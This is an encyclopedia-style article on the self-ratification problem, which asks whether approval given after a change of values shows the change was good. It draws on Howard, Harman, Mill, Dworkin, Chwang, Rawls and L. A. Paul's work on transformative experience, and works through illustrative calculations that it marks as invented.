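# Judging a change of values by later approval: the self-ratification problem

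## Why approval after a change of values may prove nothing

The self-ratification problem, which arises in ethics, decision theory and psychology, is that later approval of a change in values may not show that the change was good. People and societies whose values have changed usually approve of the change, but they judge it by their new values. A person whose values had got worse might approve just as strongly.

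A value change is a change in what a person or society cares about for its own sake, not in their factual beliefs. The earlier self and the later self are the same person before and after the change, each with the values held at that time. Later approval, or endorsement, is a favourable judgement of the change by the later self or the changed society. Self-ratification is approval that the change itself produces, so it would follow whether or not the change was an improvement.

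### The clown who blessed his father

In 1962 the American journalist A. J. Liebling told a story about an old clown, one of the last of the Fratellini family, who explained on Paris television why good young circus clowns had become scarce. When he was a child, the clown said, "my father, bless him, broke my legs, so that I would walk comically". He added that some people would now take a poor view of that. Liebling was complaining about French laws on child labour and compulsory schooling, which kept young children out of restaurant kitchens and so, he thought, lowered the standard of cooking in Paris.

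Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, uses this supposedly true anecdote against the familiar parental defence "you'll be glad I did it". She imagines the father reasoning that clowning is the best profession in the world, that a proper clown has to walk comically, and that the boy will one day be glad, just as the father is glad that his own father did the same to him. The forecast may be sound, since the son did grow up to bless his father. But when Howard asks whether the father was justified, her answer is "obviously no", and few readers will disagree.

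The old man approves of what his father did, but he judges it with a clown's pride in the walk and in the family trade, and he has that pride because of what his father did. If his legs had been sound, he might well have grown up with other aims. His approval therefore may not be independent evidence that his father acted well.

Howard illustrates the circularity with a case from the political philosopher John Rawls, in which a psychiatrist considers a treatment that will make a patient give up one philosophical belief for another. The justification is that the patient will be glad afterwards, but she will be glad because he administered the treatment. The treatment's effect on her explains why she will be glad, but it gives no reason for thinking the treatment permissible.

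Approval can still count as evidence even if the change helped produce it. Every value has some causal history, as Howard points out in reply to Rawls, and parents shape their children's values all the time without asking. A child who dreads piano lessons may remember them fondly at forty, partly because of the lessons themselves. If that alone discredited the approval, no adult's judgment of their own upbringing would be worth hearing. Howard adds that the psychiatrist's patient might come to have her own reasons for the new belief, which she could defend without mentioning the treatment.

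So the approval is circular only if the change causes it and would have caused it whether or not the change was good. Some piano pupils grow up grateful and others grow up bored and resentful, depending partly on whether the music turned out to be worth having. But suppose the psychiatrist's treatment implants gratitude along with whatever belief he chooses. The patient would thank him whether the belief was true or false, so her thanks are no evidence of which it was.

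### Approval as evidence and approval as authority

People appeal to later approval either as evidence that a change of values was good or as authority, meaning that the approval itself is supposed to make the change good, or at least permissible. Much confusion comes from failing to distinguish these two uses.

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives an ordinary example of the evidential use. One evening, she was choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and concluded that she should work. Harman thinks this is good reasoning, although it can fail. Things will go better if she works, which explains both why she should work and why she will be glad. Her future gladness is a sign that she has reason to work, as a high thermometer reading is a sign of fever. Harman expressly does not claim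 that the gladness makes the choice right. She contrasts her position with the view that well-being consists in having satisfied desires. On that view, the desires a person will have satisfied after a choice help to make it right.

The authoritative use of later approval resembles consent. A patient's consent makes permissible an operation that would otherwise be an assault, even if the patient is a poor judge of surgery. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, whom Howard quotes, extended this idea to children as "future-oriented consent", in which parents who restrict a child are betting that the child will later see the restriction as wise. The idea is attractive because adults disagree about whether home schooling is good for a particular child, and appealing to what the child will come to endorse seems to let parents decide without first settling that disagreement. It also requires them to consider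 the child's own attitudes, though only the future ones.

Later approval is not evidence that a change of values was good if the person would have approved either way. Harman describes a drug that would lead her to make terrible choices and be delighted with them, and an expedition on which misleading evidence would convince her that she had made an important discovery. In both cases she can confidently predict that she will be glad, but she would be foolish to act on that prediction.

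Later approval also fails as a source of authority. If it confers permission, then anyone with the power to reshape other people's values can produce the permission afterwards, and reshaping them more thoroughly makes that permission more secure. That cannot be right, because consent is meant to protect people from this kind of power. Timing is also a problem, since the father acted before his son had consented to anything, and Howard notes that philosophers dispute whether consent can work retroactively at all.

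Later approval can be enough for one of the two uses and not the other, even in the same case. The old clown's approval may well settle whether he has a grievance against his father, because a grievance is his to give up. But it hardly shows that breaking his legs as a child was good for him, or that the next father in the family may do the same.

### Comparing across time and comparing across outcomes

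A later verdict has to be compared with another verdict, and there are two candidates. Comparison across time uses the verdict of the person's earlier self. In the clown's case, it compares the verdict of the boy with the broken legs to that of the old man on television. Comparison across outcomes compares the verdicts the same person would reach after each option. For the clown, this means imagining him at the same age if nobody had broken his legs, and asking what he would think of his father's restraint.

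The son presumably objects as a boy to having his legs broken and approves as an old man. He judges each time by the values he has then, so the disagreement shows that his values changed but not whether they improved. Howard supposes that the son would also have been glad, and reasonably so, if his father had left his legs unbroken. The father can then expect approval whichever way he acts, so that expectation does not by itself favour breaking the legs.

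In one of Harman's cases of this kind, a fourteen-year-old who is considering having a child now can predict that she will love the child and be glad of her choice. If she waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will love that one and be glad she waited. The same reasoning supports both conceiving now and waiting, so it must fail for at least one of the choices. Harman uses another case to show that picking the choice one would be more glad of does not fix the reasoning. Mary has four children and barely manages, and she knows that a fifth would leave all of them considerably worse off. If she has the fifth child, she will love it and find the thought of its never having existed unbearable. If she does not, she will feel the milder satisfaction of having been prudent. Having the fifth child would therefore leave her more glad, even though she knows she should not have it.

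Harman prefers having spent the evening working at her desk, and she would have had the same preference if she had gone to the film. The clown's preference for a comic walk, by contrast, exists in only one outcome, as far as anyone can tell. Harman credits the philosopher Caspar Hare with a similar principle, that a preference which will exist only if one makes a choice cannot justify making it. She doubts that this is the full explanation, because a preference might exist in both outcomes and still mislead. Her own explanation depends on how love and attachment make gladness reasonable. Howard bases a rule for choosing on the comparison between outcomes.

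The two comparisons also require different observations. A researcher can question the same person before and after a change, if she starts before it happens. She cannot question that person as they would have been on the other path, so the comparison across outcomes has to rely on other people who took that path, and on the assumption that they are similar enough to stand in.

### How far a verdict shifts the odds

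A small calculation shows how little approval may be worth as evidence. Call a value change drift if it has no tendency towards the better. Suppose that 95% of people whose values improved approve of the change, and that 90% of people whose values drifted do too. These figures are invented for illustration. Take 1,000 people of each kind, so the chance that a given person improved is one half before we know whether they approve.

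| | Approve | Disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people who improved | 950 | 50 |
| 1,000 people who drifted | 900 | 100 |
| Share of the column who improved | about 51% | about 33% |

Of the 1,850 people who approve, 950 improved. That is about 51%, little more than one percentage point above an even chance. Of the 150 who disapprove, only 50 improved, or 33%. Approval therefore multiplies the odds of improvement by 95/90, or about 1.06, while disapproval halves them. If many people went through the same change and judged it independently, it would take about thirteen approvals to offset one disapproval. Members of a congregation or a regiment rarely judge independently of one another, so in practice the number would be higher.

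Regret can therefore be more informative than approval, because approval is what everyone expects. Regret is also rarer, and in the example only 150 of the 2,000 people express it.

Approval is evidence of improvement only if people whose values improved approve more often than people whose values drifted. If 95% of the improved group but only 30% of the drifted group approved, approval would raise the chance of improvement from 50% to 76%. If both groups approved at the same rate, whatever that rate was, the chance would stay at 50%, which is self-ratification in its pure form. A finding that 95% of people approve of a change they went through is thus almost useless without knowing how many would have approved had the change been for the worse.

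Regret, too, is evidence only if people whose values improved express it more or less often than people whose values drifted, and it could even be a sign of improvement. Better values might make people harder on themselves, or more troubled by how the change came about. If 90% of those whose values improved and 95% of those whose values drifted approved of the change, and the rest regretted it, an expression of regret would raise the chance of improvement from 50% to 67%.

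### A society that drifts and sees progress

The same difficulty arises for whole societies. In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), Herbert Butterfield complained of historians whose story of the past was "the ratification if not the glorification of the present" (quoted by the American Historical Association). In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008), Obert cites free speech, democracy and the end of slavery as signs of moral progress. Subhan answers that someone who measures progress only by distance from the present will see progress in a random walk. *"Moral Progress" vs. the Simple Passage of Time* reports that readers of the blog Cold Takes raised a similar objection to the advice to act in ways that later generations would admire. They argued that our descendants will condemn us as we condemn our ancestors, and that both verdicts reflect only random change.

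A simple model makes the claim exact. Let a society have 100 values, each of them a yes or a no, and let 5 of them, picked at random, flip in every generation. Write a(k) for the expected share of values on which the society of k generations ago agrees with today's. One generation further back, a value that agreed still agrees with probability 0.95, and a value that disagreed comes to agree with probability 0.05. So

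a(k+1) = 0.95 a(k) + 0.05 (1 − a(k)) = 0.05 + 0.9 a(k).

Since a(0) = 1, the solution is a(k) = (1 + 0.9^k)/2.

| Generations back | Expected agreement with today's values |
|---|---|
| 20 | 56% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 5 | about 80% |
| 1 | 95% |

In the far past, expected agreement with today's values approaches 50%, the same as if each value had been chosen by tossing a coin. The process has no goal, but reading down the table gives the impression of a society that began in near-total confusion and has approached the right answers faster and faster. The formula also applies to the future, where expected agreement with today's values falls to 95% after one more generation and to 67% after ten. People in every generation would see agreement with their own values rise up to their time and, if they could see the future, fall after it.

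We should expect a society to approve more of its recent past than of its distant past whether its values are really improving or only changing. The rising curve is therefore weak evidence either way, and it does not show that moral progress is an illusion.

The model's values flip independently, whereas real values are connected, so an argument against one kind of inherited rank tends to spread to others. The model also gives every value the same weight and the same chance of flipping back. One could check that last assumption against history, because it implies that over twenty generations about 64 of the 100 values would flip at least once, and about 20 of those would end up where they started. A record with far fewer returns would be evidence against pure chance. It would not yet be evidence of progress, because values can also drift steadily toward what is merely comfortable or useful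 to the powerful.

The model also gives today's society a perfect score, because it scores societies by their distance from the present. Yudkowsky's first reply to the simplest version of the argument is that people do not automatically think they are the best possible. Someone who finds fault with her own society is using a standard other than distance from the present. This reply helps only partly, because she acquired that standard too from the society that raised her.

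Most importantly, the model leaves out reasons. People sometimes change their values because of an argument, and it matters whether the losing side could have recognized its force. Williams (2000), in *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline*, calls the history of a change "vindicatory" if it gives holders of both the old and the new outlook reason to see the change as an improvement. The natural sciences often meet this condition, since a later theory typically explains the appearances that supported the earlier one and preserves it as a special case. Williams doubts that the rise of liberalism does. Liberals won, but to have won an argument they would have needed to share some aim with the defenders of the old order that liberal ideas served better. There is little reason to think the two sides shared such an aim until late in the process, because the relevant ideas of freedom and reason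 "were themselves involved in the change". A modern liberal can still say that the old order was wrong, but on Williams's account this says rather little, because the arguments against the old outlook already assume that such outlooks should be rejected.

### Whose verdict counts

Philosophers disagree about how to judge a change of values if later approval cannot settle the matter alone. Some still trust the changed person, who has known both conditions. Others hold that neither the earlier nor the later self can settle it when the change is a transformative experience, one that alters a person's core preferences and that nobody can know the nature of beforehand. Defenders of aspiration, a deliberate and gradual effort to acquire a value one does not yet fully grasp, think that people can learn values. Critics of adaptive preferences, which people form or keep because better options were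 unavailable, distrust contentment that grew out of deprivation. Another view is that people can affirm something in their past, meaning they are glad, all things considered, that it happened, without approving of its causes. Some would allow precommitment, in which an earlier self limits what a later self can do. The two-sided test counts a value change as good only if both selves approve of it.

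## The view that the changed person is the better judge

People who trust later approval point out that the later self has experienced life both before and after the change. A man who takes up the cello at fifty remembers what his evenings were like before, whereas at forty-nine he could only guess what they would be like afterwards. On this view, his later verdict on the cello deserves more weight because he was better informed when he gave it.

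John Stuart Mill held that individuals are usually the best judges of their own interests, but in *Principles of Political Economy* he made exceptions that favour the later self. "The uncultivated cannot be competent judges of cultivation," he wrote, and the people who most need to become wiser usually want it least. He also distrusted people who try to decide irrevocably what will be good for them in the distant future. He thought a person's judgment deserves deference when it rests on actual, and especially present, experience, and much less when the person forms it beforehand. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), quotes both passages as limits that Mill himself put on trust in individual judgment.

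### Mill's competent judges

Mill turned the same thought into a test in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, where he wanted to show that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and do not merely contain more pleasure. The test has four steps:

1. Take two pleasures and find people who have experienced both.
2. Ask which they prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they are morally obliged to prefer it.
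3. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, that one is the more desirable.
4. If they would keep it even though it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other, it is superior in quality.

Mill adds that a fool who disagrees with Socrates about whose life is better knows only his own side of the question, while Socrates knows both.

To apply Mill's test to a change of values, we replace the two pleasures with two ways of life. The test then requires more evidence than later approval usually provides, because "all or almost all" of the people who have experienced both lives must prefer the same one, including those who moved in the opposite direction. Suppose that 100 people moved from farms to the city, 100 moved from the city to farms, and 95 in each group prefer the life they ended up with. Then 95 of the first group and 5 of the second prefer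 the city, which is 100 out of 200, so the test favors neither life. If instead 80 of the people who moved to farms preferred the city, the total would be 175 out of 200, or about 88%, and the city would have a good claim to be the better life. A researcher who questioned only the people who moved to the city would find 95% approval in both cases and could not tell them apart.

A common objection to Mill is that having known both lives does not make a judge neutral between them. Mill admitted that many people who can enjoy the higher pleasures sink into the lower ones, but replied that they have usually lost the capacity for the higher ones first. He doubted that anyone who "remained equally susceptible" to both had ever calmly preferred the lower. Equal susceptibility is a sensible requirement, but many value changes destroy it. A recruit who has come to love his regiment may remember enjoying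 civilian life but no longer feel its attraction. Mill also seems to apply the requirement in only one direction. He disqualifies the reader of poetry who takes to drink and loses his taste for poems, but he does not ask whether a drinker who takes to poetry can still enjoy drinking.

H. L. A. Hart, whom Dworkin quotes, complained that Mill gave the average person the psychology of "a middle-aged man whose desires are relatively fixed". Such a man would gain information from new experience without changing his standards, so his later judgment would be the better one, but the self-ratification problem concerns people whose standards have changed.

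Memory can also distort the later self's judgment. The philosopher Peter Gardner described a nostalgia effect, in which people forget the unpleasant parts of their past, and a dismissive effect, in which adults treat the sufferings of childhood, including their own, as unimportant. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, replies that people make the same errors about the future, viewing it too favorably and discounting pains still to come. This is a fair answer to anyone who would ignore the later self altogether, but it gives little support to the claim that the later self is the *better* judge, because it implies that both selves are prone to the same kinds of mistake.

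The later self has not lived both of the relevant lives either. The cellist remembers being forty-nine, but he has never been a sixty-year-old who did not take up the cello. Howard reports that Harman counts this gap among the things that can undermine reasoning from future gladness, since a person may be glad of a choice only because they cannot identify with the person they would otherwise have become.

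### Consent that arrives afterwards

The view has practical consequences when someone wants to override another person's wishes for that person's own good. Dworkin roughly defines paternalism as interference with someone's liberty that is justified entirely by that person's own welfare, happiness or values. He thinks parents may restrict children because children lack some of the capacities that rational decisions require and, for example, find it very hard to put off a pleasure for long. He intends his idea of future-oriented consent to limit this power. If parents have no reason to expect that the child will come to see the wisdom of a restriction, they lose part of their justification for it.

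Dworkin is more cautious about adults. He warns against the argument that people are not really being forced if they are made to do what they would choose if fully rational. But he does appeal to hindsight in the case of a driver who knows the statistics on road injuries and still insists that the inconvenience of fastening a seat belt outweighs the risk. Dworkin thinks this driver gives inconvenience the wrong weight, and that part of what this means is that after a serious accident he would look back and admit that the inconvenience had not been so bad.

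This driver would know more about injury than he did before, but his injury does not make him a better judge of whether a small chance of it was worth the trouble of avoiding. Most drivers who leave their belts off on a given day get home safely, and they could look back just as confidently on the trouble they saved. A fair appeal to hindsight would have to weigh both verdicts by how likely each outcome was. In his final proposal for adults, Dworkin asks which restrictions fully rational people would agree to in advance, as a kind of insurance against their own lapses, so the proposal does not depend on anyone's actual later approval. He thinks such people would most readily accept restrictions that preserve or improve a person's ability to consider and carry out their own decisions.

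Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, relied more directly on what the person actually comes to accept. A paternalistic act seems to violate a right to be left alone, but people can give up their rights by consenting, and Carter allowed them to consent afterwards. According to Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, Carter requires that the person consent explicitly before or after the act, or be disposed afterwards to consent if asked or if given some relevant piece of information.

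Taken alone, these conditions would allow brainwashing. In her master's thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (1974), Carter denied that consent is enough when someone gains it by "warping" the subject's preferences, or when it depends on missing information or a logical error. According to Phipps-Morgan's undergraduate thesis, *Autonomy and Paternalism* (2012), the 1977 version of the rule requires that the interference not itself cause the later consent.

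How much this rule excludes is unclear. If it excludes every approval that the interference helped to cause, it excludes the grateful piano pupil's too. If it excludes only warped preferences, we need to know what counts as warping, and people who disagree about whether a change was good will probably disagree about that too.

The rule works best when nobody's values change. Mill imagined an official who sees a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge and, having no time to warn him, seizes him and turns him back. Chwang thinks subsequent consent explains well why this is permissible. Once the man learns that the bridge is unsafe, he will approve of having been stopped, because he already valued his life before the official intervened. That makes the example convincing, but it also means we can learn little from it about cases in which the concern behind the approval is new.

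### Gratitude is not consent

Chwang's defence of Carter's idea begins by asking what consent is. Many critics had treated subsequent consent as a kind of gratitude. Van De Veer described a gang that knocks out a traveller, who then misses a plane that later explodes. The traveller is glad, but he may still think the gang wronged him and demand compensation. Chwang agrees, and gives a smaller example in which a prankster throws a bag into a river, not knowing that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled inside. The owner can be glad that the bag is gone and still ask the prankster to pay for it.

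According to Chwang, consent instead means not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to complain or be compensated. Someone can do this without welcoming what happened. For example, Chwang did not want a graduate student to cite one of his unpublished drafts, but when the student asked permission afterwards, he did not mind.

Howard also distinguishes accepting an outcome from *endorsing* the decision that led to it. Endorsing a decision means regarding the decision itself as justified. If a parent gambles a child's modest college fund on slot machines and quadruples it, the child may happily accept the money and still think that the parent should never have risked it.

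These distinctions matter when someone offers "they were glad afterwards" as a defence, because people can easily be glad about an outcome and may still have a serious grievance.

Chwang's main argument is that subsequent consent is no worse than prior consent, since every objection to one applies equally to the other. Tziporah Kasachkoff asked what to say about a person who becomes grateful for an interference and then comes to regret it. Chwang answers that people also change their minds before an interference. If a patient refuses while sober and agrees a day later while drunk, the second answer is not authoritative just because it came last. Chwang therefore judges each answer by how calm, informed and rational the person was when giving it. This seems right, but it means that a verdict gains no authority from being later, so if the changed person is the better judge, it must be because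 of something else about them.

The hardest case for Chwang is a man who has sex with unwilling partners because he has good reason to believe that they will not mind afterwards. Chwang grants, at least for the sake of argument, that this is wrong. He explains this by saying that sexual relations need special rules, under which a refusal usually outweighs consent given at another time. Critics could reasonably ask why the same rules should not apply to other serious intrusions on an adult who has refused.

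### Two believers who exchange creeds

Rawls describes a case in which people refuse a change to their values and later approve of it. Two believers hold opposed creeds, and somebody converts each to the other's creed against their will. In time, both sincerely accept their new creeds. Rawls holds that the treatment is still not permitted. If later approval made it permissible, the same reasoning would permit converting both of them back, provided they would approve of that too.

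The example is also a problem for Mill's test. Both believers have held both creeds, so both have the experience that is supposed to make the later self the better judge, yet they reach opposite verdicts. If the creeds contradict each other, at least one of the believers now approves of a mistake.

Howard's reply to Rawls, that a patient may come to have her own reasons for the new belief, depends on how the treatment produces her approval. If the treatment implants the approval directly, the approval adds almost no support for the change. If her new outlook develops over time and she can argue for it, her approval is more than an effect of the treatment. Chwang similarly argues that brainwashing "short-circuits the subject's own mind", whereas an ordinary upbringing leaves children able to think about what they have been taught. He admits that he leaves the exact boundary between legitimate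 and illegitimate causes unclear. He also notes that children raised in a cult are a different problem from brainwashed adults, because the children had no earlier opinion to weigh against the later one.

The reply does show that later approval is not worthless. But each of the two believers may be able to defend their new creed without mentioning the process, and their reasons would still conflict. To find out who is right, we would have to examine those reasons, and someone who had never held either creed could do that too. The believers' experience may help them state their reasons well, but once they have done so, their approval itself adds little.

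Even excellent reasons might not excuse the process. Howard's argument is mainly about parents, who cannot avoid shaping their children's values and so cannot wait for permission. But the person who converts the two believers could have argued with them instead.

### Patients whom doctors detain

Involuntary psychiatric admission looks like a promising case for trusting the later self. Dworkin lists it among his examples of paternalism when the purpose is to stop patients from harming themselves. If an illness has temporarily distorted someone's judgment, and treatment restores it, then the recovered patient is calmer and better informed than the patient who refused. The recovered patient may also be judging by the values they had before the illness, in which case their approval does not come from values that the treatment gave them. (Some patients try to settle the matter beforehand, by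 writing instructions while they are well.)

The argument depends on how we identify recovery. If doctors count a patient's agreement that the admission was necessary as a sign of recovery, then recovered patients will approve almost by definition, and those who still object will seem ill. To test the argument fairly, we would have to establish recovery in some other way, such as by how well patients manage their lives, before asking whether they approve of the admission.

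The wording of the question also matters. A woman might say her admission was justified, because she was in danger, but feel no gratitude, because the staff treated her roughly. Another might be grateful for a stay in which she met her closest friend and still think the doctors had no good reason to detain her. A survey that recorded each woman only as satisfied or dissatisfied would misreport at least one of them.

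Patients who drop out can affect the approval rate more than the wording does. In another invented example, a hospital detains 200 people, researchers manage to interview 100 of them a year later, and 60 say the admission was justified. The researchers could report 60% approval, but the true figure would be 30% if all the missing patients disapproved and 80% if they all approved. The missing patients may well differ from the others, since someone who is still angry with a hospital has a reason not to answer its letters.

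Approval can also come too late to guide the doctors, or never come at all. Van De Veer objected that a person might be struck by lightning before consenting, which would make the rightness of the interference depend on luck. Chwang answers that we can judge the doctors by what they could reasonably expect, just as we would judge a surgeon who was deceived into thinking a patient had agreed. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* holds that if patients recover and still object, any further interference is wrong, but the original interference was not, so long as nobody knew at the time that they would not consent. This position also requires doctors to take former patients' refusals as seriously as their thanks, since those refusals are part of what the doctors know when a similar patient arrives.

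## The view that neither self can settle it: transformative experience

In *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), the opening chapter of a book on transformative experience, the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some choices leave nobody well placed to judge them. People do not know what the new life will be like until they are living it, and by then they judge it by preferences it gave them. Her main real-life example is having a first child.

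### From durian to vampires

Paul starts from the standard account of rational choice, in which a person gives each possible outcome a value, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. Paul thinks that in personal matters we usually find the values by imagining what each future would be like to live through.

That method can fail even for a choice as small as what to eat for breakfast. In a talk for the website Edge, Paul imagines a traveller in Thailand choosing between pineapple, which she likes, and durian, which she has never tasted. She cannot tell from descriptions such as "vanilla ice cream by a sewer" how durian will taste to her, so she has no value to put into the calculation. Paul calls the first taste *epistemically* transformative because a person learns something from it that they can learn only by having the experience.

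The traveller could use statistics instead. Suppose she rates pineapple 6 out of 10, while half of first-time tasters rate durian 10 and the other half rate it 0. Durian then has an expected value of 5, so she should order the pineapple. Paul accepts that people can choose this way, but finds it unsatisfying for major decisions because it replaces a person's own view of her future with facts about people in general. This hardly matters for breakfast. Eating durian does not change what the traveller wants from a meal, so her ratings before and after use the same scale.

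Some experiences are also *personally* transformative, meaning they change a person's core preferences. Paul's example is a single chance to become a vampire. The bite is painless and brings immortality, strength and new senses, and modern vampires drink only the blood of animals. Your friends, who used to share your interests and views, have all accepted. They say that life has a purpose it never had before and that they would never go back. Paul thinks their testimony has some value, but that it would be a mistake to rely on it alone, since their preferences are now "the ones vampires have, not the ones humans have".

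Suppose your vampire friends rate their lives at 9 and you rate your human life at 6. Their rating seems to favour becoming a vampire, but a human who somehow knew exactly what it was like to live on blood and sleep in a coffin might give the same life a 2. In *Vampires and life decisions*, an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, Paul asks which assessment should determine who you become. You have only your human values when you choose, but the person who has to live with the choice will have a vampire's values. Neither fact clearly gives one set of values authority over the other.

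In this example the conflict would remain even if the human knew everything about vampire life. In the *International Encyclopedia of Ethics* (2020), Marcus Arvan credits R. A. Briggs with a similar point, that shifting preferences are a problem for decision theory even when people can know beforehand what the new experience will be like. The self-ratification problem arises from the shift in preferences alone. Showing that people can imagine parenthood quite accurately would therefore answer only half of Paul's argument.

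### Who is asking?

Edna Ullmann-Margalit, an Israeli philosopher, raised much of this problem earlier. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for the very small or the very large. As Oxford University Press (2021) explains her view, a shopper facing identical boxes of corn flakes has nothing to deliberate about and just picks one. Weighing the options makes sense only for medium-sized decisions.

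Big decisions change the beliefs and desires that a person would use to weigh them. Ullmann-Margalit calls the deliberate kind "opting". A person who opts knows that the decision will change them at the core, cannot take it back, and remains aware of the life they turned down. Arvan's example is Edward VIII, who abdicated the British throne for the woman he loved. On Arvan's reading, Ullmann-Margalit concludes that people have to make such decisions without reasons, as a leap in the dark.

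In a note she describes a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring as he had feared, and was happy. She calls him Old Person before the change and New Person after it. Old Person did not want to have New Person's preferences, but New Person had them and approved of having them. When she considers whether he chose rightly, she replies, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

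This man's forecast was correct, so ignorance was not his problem. His view about which preferences he wanted to have did not settle the matter, because it changed along with everything else.

Still, such a man seems to have some reasons. Fatherhood may change his idea of a good evening without changing his wish to be healthy, solvent and on good terms with his wife. If having a child would clearly have ruined his health, finances and marriage, both Old Person and New Person would have had a reason against it. The conflict between them is serious only if the values they share do not settle the choice.

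The same difficulty affects public policy. Sunstein and Paul (2024), in *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony*, discuss the idea that a legal intervention is good if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves", and argue that this test gives no determinate answer for certain decisions. For example, a subsidy might persuade hesitant couples to have children. If the couples would be equally glad with or without children, their own judgment supports both having the subsidy and not having it.

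### Choosing in order to find out

Paul argues that people can still have reasons for such choices. They may not know what parenthood will be like, but they can know whether they want to discover who they would become as parents. Someone who values that discovery for its own sake can rationally have a child, and someone who would rather not find out can rationally decline, since each choice rests on a value the person already has.

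However, the change may remove that value too. Arvan reports the objection that choosers cannot know whether they will come to regret having pursued the experience for the sake of discovery. Suppose a woman enters a convent to find out who she will become there. After ten years she is devout and regards her old curiosity about herself as vanity. She may be glad to be a nun but think she entered for a bad reason. Another woman might leave the convent wishing she had stayed at home. In both cases the later self condemns the reason for entering that the earlier self approved of.

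Paul could reply that she is explaining how to choose rationally, and that no way of choosing can guarantee later approval. This is a fair defence, but the proposal then only lets the earlier self decide by one of her present values. It does not show whether the change was an improvement. A love of discovery would support joining a criminal gang as strongly as entering a convent if both lives were equally unfamiliar.

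*Choosing to be changed* makes a related criticism. If people chose only for the sake of discovery, they would be ignoring their moral reasons, including what they owe to others affected by the decision. The paper acknowledges that Paul allows people to decide on other grounds too, but argues that she still gives too much weight to what the future will feel like.

### What a randomised trial would miss

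A randomised trial, the most careful form of comparison across outcomes, might seem to solve the problem. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups, give one group the experience, and compare the averages.

Paul and the sociologist Kieran Healy (2018), in *Transformative Treatments*, argue that this is not enough. In their thought experiment, psychologists recruit undergraduates, ask them all what they think of vampires, and then have a vampire bite half of them. When the psychologists ask again later, the control group's opinions have not changed, but everyone in the bitten group strongly favours being a vampire and none of them wants to go back.

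The students may always have wanted vampire life without knowing it, as the psychologists might conclude, or the bite may have replaced their preferences with new ones, which vampire life then satisfied. Both explanations predict the same results. We know the second is right only because the story stipulates what vampire bites do, whereas researchers studying a real experience would be running the trial to learn what that experience does.

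The invented ratings from earlier show what is missing:

| | Judged by human values | Judged by vampire values |
|---|---|---|
| Vampire life | not observed | 9 (bitten group) |
| Human life | 6 (control group) | not observed |

The trial's measured gain is three points whether or not vampire life is better by the students' old values. Vampire life might also have rated a 9 by those values, in which case the bite gave the students something they already had reason to want. But if it would have rated a 2, the bite made their lives worse by the values they held beforehand, and it also changed those values.

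Paul and Healy also conclude that the control group stops being a proper match once the treatment has replaced the treated group's preferences. They compare this to an assistant who pushes the subjects out through a side door and brings in different people. The comparison goes a little too far, because the control group still shows how the bitten students would have answered without the bite. The trial therefore measures the bite's effect on reported satisfaction, but it cannot show that this effect benefited the students who enrolled.

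In their second thought experiment, which is closer to real research, psychologists randomly assign some students to an introductory economics course, and those students become more selfish and less altruistic. Many say that their earlier lives were full of irrational decisions and that they would never go back. The course may have indoctrinated them, or it may have helped them act on preferences they already had. Measuring selfishness beforehand and comparing students with similar scores would make the estimate of the course's effect more precise, but it would not show which explanation is right. The students can't settle the question either. Those who say they have become more rational may be repeating what the course taught them, and those who say it changed them may be embarrassed by their earlier views.

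Researchers can rarely produce such changes on demand, although the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*'s entry on transformative experience mentions laboratory studies of psychedelic drugs as an exception. In *A Transformative Trip?*, Beit, Blevins and Evans analysed interviews with 26 people who had attended psychedelic retreats. Twenty reported insights that seemed unavailable without the drug, and 25 reported a change in their identity, values, desires or behaviour, most often in behaviour. People who choose to go on a retreat may already be ready to change, and a randomised trial could help with that problem but would leave the same two cells of the table empty.

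A partial remedy is to measure things that both selves care about. If humans and vampires both dislike pain, a trial can compare how much pain they feel. That would not settle the value of immortality or sunlight, but it might reveal a change that left people worse off in those shared respects.

### The past can become foreign too

The bitten students might fill one of the empty cells by looking back, since they were once human and can presumably say what human life was worth. Paul assumes that people who go through a transformation still know what life was like before it. In *What must be lost*, Bailey (2023) disputes this for changes of sensibility. By sensibility she means a person's emotional orientation to the world, such as a sense of what is beautiful, funny or dull.

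She argues first that people partly reconstruct their memories of past feelings from their present attitudes. She cites studies in which the psychologist Linda Levine and her colleagues asked people to recall their emotions about events such as a political candidate's defeat. The more people's opinions had changed since the event, the less accurately they recalled how they had felt. They seldom mistook a good feeling for a bad one, but they misjudged how strong their feelings had been.

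Bailey's second argument applies even when memory is accurate. As a child she loved anything gilded and ornate, but she now likes only symmetry and stark forms. When she looks at Fragonard's painting *The Swing*, she remembers that she used to find such pictures beautiful, and has some memory of what that was like. But the frills now strike her so immediately as awful that she cannot see them as a reason to admire the painting, and she cannot make sense of her old response.

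This strengthens the objection that Mill's competent judges may remember a former life without feeling its attraction. Bailey allows that some people keep two sensibilities at once, such as those who move between very different social worlds and have a separate sense of humour in each. They would probably judge a change better than a full convert would, but they may be hard to find among people whose values have really been replaced.

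### What testimony can establish

Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, is much more optimistic about asking other people. She argues first that it is possible to know in advance what parenthood is like. She had partly parental feelings for a sister seven years younger, and she came to love a close friend's baby while watching the friend raise it. When she had her own child, loving the child felt much as she had imagined. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry *Transformative Experience* reports Paul's reply that Harman may already have had the relevant experience, in which case becoming a parent was not transformative for her. But that reply means that we cannot call parenthood transformative in general, and would have to ask what each prospective parent already knows.

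In the other argument, Harman grants that the experience is unimaginable. Suppose many people have opened a mysterious box. They cannot describe what happened, but they are all glad they opened it, and each seems to you to be living a more fulfilling life. You now have good evidence that opening the box is worthwhile, though you have no idea what it is like. Cecile, an imaginary woman who cannot picture herself as a mother, can get similar evidence by asking parents and childless people what has been good and bad in their lives.

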